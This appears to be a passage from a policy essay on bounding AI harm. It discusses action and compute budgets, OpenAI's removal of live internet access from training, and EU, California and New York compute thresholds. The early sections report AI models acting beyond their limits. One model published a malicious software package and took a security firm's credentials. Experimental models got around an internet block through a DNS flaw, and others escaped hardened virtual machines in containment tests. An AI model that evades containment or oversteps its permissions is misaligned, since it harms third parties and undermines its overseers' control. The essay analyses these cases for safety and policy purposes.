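A single software upload can do even more harm, because the harm depends on how many people install it. Fifteen systems ran Mythos 5's package, but the same upload could have reached a thousand companies if they had installed it automatically. An affine permission, which can be used at most once, wouldn't help much, since one upload is enough. Limiting how long the package stayed online wouldn't help much either, because it was available for only about an hour and the model still got the security firm's login details in that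 time.

A cap on the total number of actions would have prevented some of this harm, but partly by luck. Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 and had decided to publish a malicious package by action 69. It didn't succeed until around action 1,400, so a limit of 1,000 actions would have stopped it. But the model spent much of that time trying to get an email address that PyPI would accept. If it had already had one, it might have published the package in its first hundred actions. The same limit would have ended Opus 4.7's run while the model was still attacking its intended target.

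A cap on the number of calls can work as a budget when no single call can do much harm. An agent limited to 20 refunds of at most $100 each can lose no more than $2,000. If one call could wipe a database or spread malicious software, the useful limit is on whether the agent has permission to make that call at all.

An agent can read public data such as opening hours any number of times without harm, but when it reads salary totals, m has to include the harm from the answer that completes a leak.

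### Training without live internet access

OpenAI now applies a yes-or-no limit to its most advanced models during training by denying them live internet access. In September, experimental models got past an existing internet block. They exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI suspended training for 11 days and resumed on October 1 without live access. The models now use a stored copy of the web (Kitson, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, 2026).

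A stored copy of web pages lets a model read them without sending anything to the people who run the sites. It could also have met the need that led AISI to allow internet access, if it had included the tools that the agents would otherwise have downloaded.

According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI's reasons are the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training. This is a good reason for a strict limit, because live internet access lets a model take actions whose worst case nobody can estimate, while its behavior is least predictable.

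Newer models behave better but still need limits on access. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. At 30% per run, the chance of at least one such action in ten independent runs is 97%. The risk in ordinary training is probably lower, because the exercise had no solution within its permitted scope and the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

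The decision also leaves models without practice using live services, which customers will expect them to use. Some mistakes that would have happened in training may happen after release instead. By then the models will have had safety training and additional safeguards, but they will also have many more users.

OpenAI also cannot assume that the training environment is offline. When it had its strongest models attack the new containment, they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Even without the internet, communication between tasks could let agents combine results that each task's own checks had classified as harmless.

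OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the strongest models now test containment continually, which is a way to check what a proof about permissions assumes. OpenAI can also stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That could interrupt a long attack, but a single command to delete a database might take less than a second.

### An attack that needed no access

Removing internet access does little to stop a model from producing harmful knowledge by reasoning and calculation. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing.

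The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work an attacker has to do. Cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, would reduce the work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

Finding a flaw like this takes a description of the method and enough computing time, but no access to anyone else's systems. A model could do it offline, so a type checker would find no forbidden network call. A spending cap of $50,000 might have stopped the work, but it would also have stopped harmless research that cost the same. Nobody could have set the right charge beforehand, because after two years of review the experts still didn't know the flaw was there.

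No harm followed, because nobody had started using HAWK and Anthropic published the result. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). If banks and governments had already adopted HAWK and a criminal had found the flaw first, the computing would still have cost about $100,000, but many of those institutions' signatures might no longer have been trustworthy.

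## Training-compute thresholds compared with nuclear material accounting

The attack on HAWK needed computing time but no access to anyone else's systems. One possible response is to limit computing itself, much as governments limit the materials for nuclear weapons. Nuclear material accounting is a useful comparison because it is an additive budget that can bound catastrophic harm.

### How inspectors account for plutonium and uranium

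The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. Its basic unit of material is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists the current values.

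| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg |
| Uranium-235 in less enriched uranium | 75 kg |

Uranium-235 is the part of natural uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, so getting 75 kg of it takes more than ten tonnes of natural uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235.

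At the end of each period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and has 108 kg left, 2 kg (a quarter of a significant quantity) is unaccounted for.

The harm from stolen nuclear material has a threshold. If a bomb takes 8 kg, a thief can make one by stealing 4 kg from each of two plants, though neither theft would be enough alone. An additive budget still works, because if every bomb needs at least m kilograms, K missing kilograms can make at most K / m bombs. The budget's charges therefore put an upper bound on the harm, even though the harm is superadditive. But one ledger has to cover both plants, because separate ledgers would each show a loss that looks too small to matter.

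Four conditions make this possible.

1. **The material is necessary.** Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium, enriched uranium or a similar material, however skilled they are.
2. **It is conserved.** Dividing 8 kg between two people leaves 8 kg in total. Reactors do produce new plutonium, but they make it from uranium that is also in the accounts.
3. **It can be measured.** Inspectors can weigh and sample it, even years after its production.
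4. **The dangerous amount is stable.** It depends mainly on physics, so a limit that is safe today should still be safe in ten years.

The fourth condition holds only approximately, because a skilled designer needs less material. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The estimates for a 20-kiloton bomb range from 6 kg of plutonium for a designer with low technical skill to 3 kg for one with high skill. A 1-kiloton bomb might take only 1 kg, so a loss of 8 kg could be enough for eight such bombs. If these estimates are right, the IAEA's figures are too high, but a limit several times lower would correct this.

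Measurement error is more serious in large plants. Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the standard error of its annual balance is 1% of that, or 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with false alarms in only 5% of years, the loss would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, which is roughly 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and more frequent balances.

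Nuclear material accounting detects diversion but doesn't physically prevent it, so it protects people only if governments respond before a bomb is finished. It also misses material that was made in a secret plant and never recorded.

### Thresholds in EU, California and New York law

Several AI laws use training compute much as nuclear material accounting uses the significant quantity. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

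The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarizes the two training-compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act. A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, regulators presume that it is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses a "systemic risk". Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the second threshold, even if training has not finished.

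California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
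| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarize the training data |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

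In both states, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

A company that crosses any of these thresholds takes on more duties under these laws but may keep training. If it meets those duties, it can train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP or more. A budget's gatekeeper, by contrast, would refuse a training run that went over the limit.

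The EU comes closest to being able to stop a model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers could keep a model off the European market, but they don't limit how much compute a developer uses.

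The state laws also contain a threshold for harm. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Fifty separate incidents that each injured 40 people would hurt 2,000 people without any incident meeting the injury threshold. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form". It leaves unclear whether this exclusion applies when a model combines many public facts into something dangerous that nobody had published.

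### Adding up a model's training compute

If a threshold counted only the largest stage of training, a company could easily stay under it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add up the compute from several stages. They are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

For a typical large language model, the guidelines approximate the compute of a training run as

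C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A company can instead multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The first run takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.2 × 10¹³ = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's higher threshold. The compute figures for the company's other work are invented but plausible.

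| Use of compute | Amount, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| First training run | 7.2 | Yes |
| Generating private training data, nine-tenths of it discarded | 1.2 | Yes, all of it |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.1 | Yes |
| Training a second model, then merging its weights into the first | 1.0 | Yes |
| Exploratory research that only taught the staff better methods | 3.0 | No |
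| Safety tests | 0.5 | No |
| Training a larger model whose answers the new model imitates | 60 | No |

The counted items total 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company must notify the Commission. If everything in the table counted, the total would be seven times as high.

The result depends on how the company uses the second model. If the first model learned from the second one's answers instead of absorbing its weights, the 1.0 would not be counted. The total would be 9.5 plus the compute used to generate the answers, so the first model could stay below the threshold.

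The estimate can also be off by up to 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a second company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The modified model has taken 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but the second company added only 22% of the original compute. By the one-third rule, neither company would have to notify the Commission.

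Several companies could also modify the same model one after another. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and three companies each added 0.9 × 10²⁵, the additions would total 90% of the original compute, but no company would reach the one-third threshold. Separate ledgers for refunds had the same weakness. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk regardless of its compute, but only if it is aware of the model.

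*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, like California's law, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the compute total. But it covers a developer only if that developer has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing, so a small company that fine-tunes a published model trained with 10²⁶ operations would probably not be covered.

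### A proposal for an actual cap

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, proposed a true cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Member countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's higher threshold, and track AI chips to make sure nobody broke the ban. Under this ban, the company in the example above could not have trained its model.

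The proposal would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training. This is a large restriction on science, but a fixed cap would need something like it. If researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, 10²⁴ FLOP would eventually be enough to train the models the cap was meant to prevent.

### Compute and the four conditions

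Compute meets the first condition best, at least for building the most advanced models. *AI in 2030*, by the research group Epoch AI, calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", though it adds that data and better algorithms also matter. A company will probably need a great deal of compute to train a better model than any before it, but using an existing model does not require that much.

This is connected to the second condition. Compute is conserved in the sense that nobody can use the same hour of a chip's time twice. But the danger comes from a model's weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Two people can therefore each have the whole model, whereas splitting 8 kg of plutonium equally would leave them with 4 kg each.

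Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which is like making an imperfect copy with relatively little compute. Suppose the larger model has a trillion parameters and took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

1. The larger model writes 100 billion tokens of examples. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this costs 2 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, including these examples. By the formula above, this costs 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
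3. The total is 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of what the larger model took.

The smaller model would probably be worse overall, but it might come close on the tasks the examples covered. Its total training compute is below the thresholds for systemic risk and frontier models, and even the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

An earlier bill in the New York State Senate would have counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The final definition has no such clause, nor does the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the act. Including distilled models would have closed this gap, but it could have covered many small models that pose little danger. It would also have been hard to enforce, because people post AI-written text online, and a developer may not know which model wrote it. The European Commission gives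 a similar reason for leaving out the compute behind public synthetic data.

On the third condition, a developer can measure training compute fairly easily, but an outsider will find it much harder to check. An inspector can weigh a container of plutonium, but can't work out training compute from a model file alone. The inspector can count the model's parameters but can't see how many tokens it was trained on, and so needs honest records or a way to monitor the chips. Under California's law, officials recommending changes to a definition should consider whether outsiders can verify it.

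The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so an 8-bit calculation counts as much as a 32-bit one. This makes the total simple to calculate, but two runs with the same total can involve different amounts of useful training.

### A fixed score gets cheaper every year

Compute fails the fourth condition by the widest margin. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

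Suppose a government wants to keep a dangerous ability out of reach by capping what anyone can spend on a task. If the ability costs $1 million today, a cap just below $1 million is enough. At the average rate of decline, the same ability costs about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two, so the cap would have to fall 169-fold in two years. By then it would block almost any serious use of AI, including harmless ones.

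Nobody could confidently set the schedule for such a cap either, because the rate depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 3.23-fold on one set of competition math problems and 24.5-fold on another.

| Test or estimate | Yearly fall in cost | A $1 million cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.23-fold | $96,000 |
| Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate | 13-fold | $5,900 |
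| MATH 500 | 24.5-fold | $1,700 |

The same paper cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. By comparison, the plutonium estimates for an unskilled and a skilled bomb maker differ by a factor of two or three.

These figures are prices for using finished models, so they don't show how fast a limit on training compute would go out of date. Cheaper chips lower the price of training a model without changing the number of operations it takes, but better training methods reduce that number. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁴.

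The laws allow for updates, but in the opposite direction from the one a cap would need. The Commission can adjust its threshold to keep it in line with "the state of the art". In California, a state agency must recommend changes each year, starting by January 1, 2027, so that the definition covers models at the frontier. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, a threshold meant to cover only those runs would have to rise 16-fold in two years. If training methods also became three times as compute-efficient each year, a cap meant to keep a fixed ability out of reach would have to fall to a ninth of its original level over the same period, so a single threshold couldn't serve both purposes.

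### Compute that developers use after training

The thresholds also leave out the compute used to run a model. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is over 99%, but the model's training compute is the same as it was after one attempt. The attacker needs a way to recognize success, but in hacking that is usually easy, because the attacker can check whether the attack gained access.

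A limit on compute during use would have its own measurement problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the compute capacity of its chips grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Memory and the connections between chips also affect how fast agents run, but a count of operations doesn't include them.

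Several models can also work together. The Commission adds up the training compute of models whose weights a company merges, but not of models that only exchange messages. Ten models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each are therefore all below the EU's higher threshold, even if they work as a team with a combined training compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding up their compute wouldn't reliably measure danger either, since teams of agents sometimes do much better than a single agent and sometimes much worse.

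### A filter for deciding which models to examine

Supporters of the thresholds can accept most of this, because the laws use compute to choose which models deserve a closer look, not as a limit on harm. In its guidelines, the Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but argues that it is the most suitable one at present. It combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number, which companies can estimate before training starts, when there is no model to benchmark.

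The thresholds also spare small companies from rules that make little sense for them, which California's legislature gave as a reason for focusing on the frontier. In the EU, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it, so errors in either direction can be corrected.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, and 20 of them are above the training-compute threshold. Ten of the 1,000 are dangerous, and nine of those ten are above the threshold. Regulators would find nine of the ten dangerous models by examining only 20. The threshold would therefore work very well as a filter for choosing which models to examine, but it would fail as a cap because the tenth model could still cause the catastrophe.

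The filter may miss a growing share of dangerous models. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and require new legislation. Those risks may come soon. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Some of these models may have taken a lot of compute to train, so a threshold could still cover their developers, but it wouldn't cover the people who download them.

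Benchmarks also don't measure danger directly, and a model that matches last year's best score may be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks. Even so, a threshold based on training compute gives regulators perhaps a year to learn what a new level of ability makes possible before it spreads. The threshold is useful as a first filter, as long as regulators also test models below it and watch for incidents.

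### Dangers that need large compute

An enforceable cap on training compute would be most useful against dangers that require a more capable model than any that exists. If no current model could design a new kind of weapon or outmaneuver its developers, and training one that could took 10²⁷ FLOP, a much lower cap would delay it. Better algorithms would shorten the delay. A limit on large data centers could also restrict plans that need millions of agents running at once.

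Other dangers need only an already trained model. These include breaking into computers, identifying people from their posts and, as recent tests suggest, some forms of self-copying on ordinary devices. Suppose an attacker generates a million tokens with a 30-billion-parameter model. At two operations per parameter for each token, the attack takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A single 10²⁵ FLOP training run uses as much compute as about 170 million such attacks. A limit low enough to prevent one of them would also stop almost everyone else from using the model.

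For these dangers, controlling who has the weights matters more than counting operations, and the EU and state laws do require some developers to protect the weights from theft. That protection has to work before the weights get out because recovering them, unlike recovering 8 kg of stolen plutonium, may still leave the thief with a copy.
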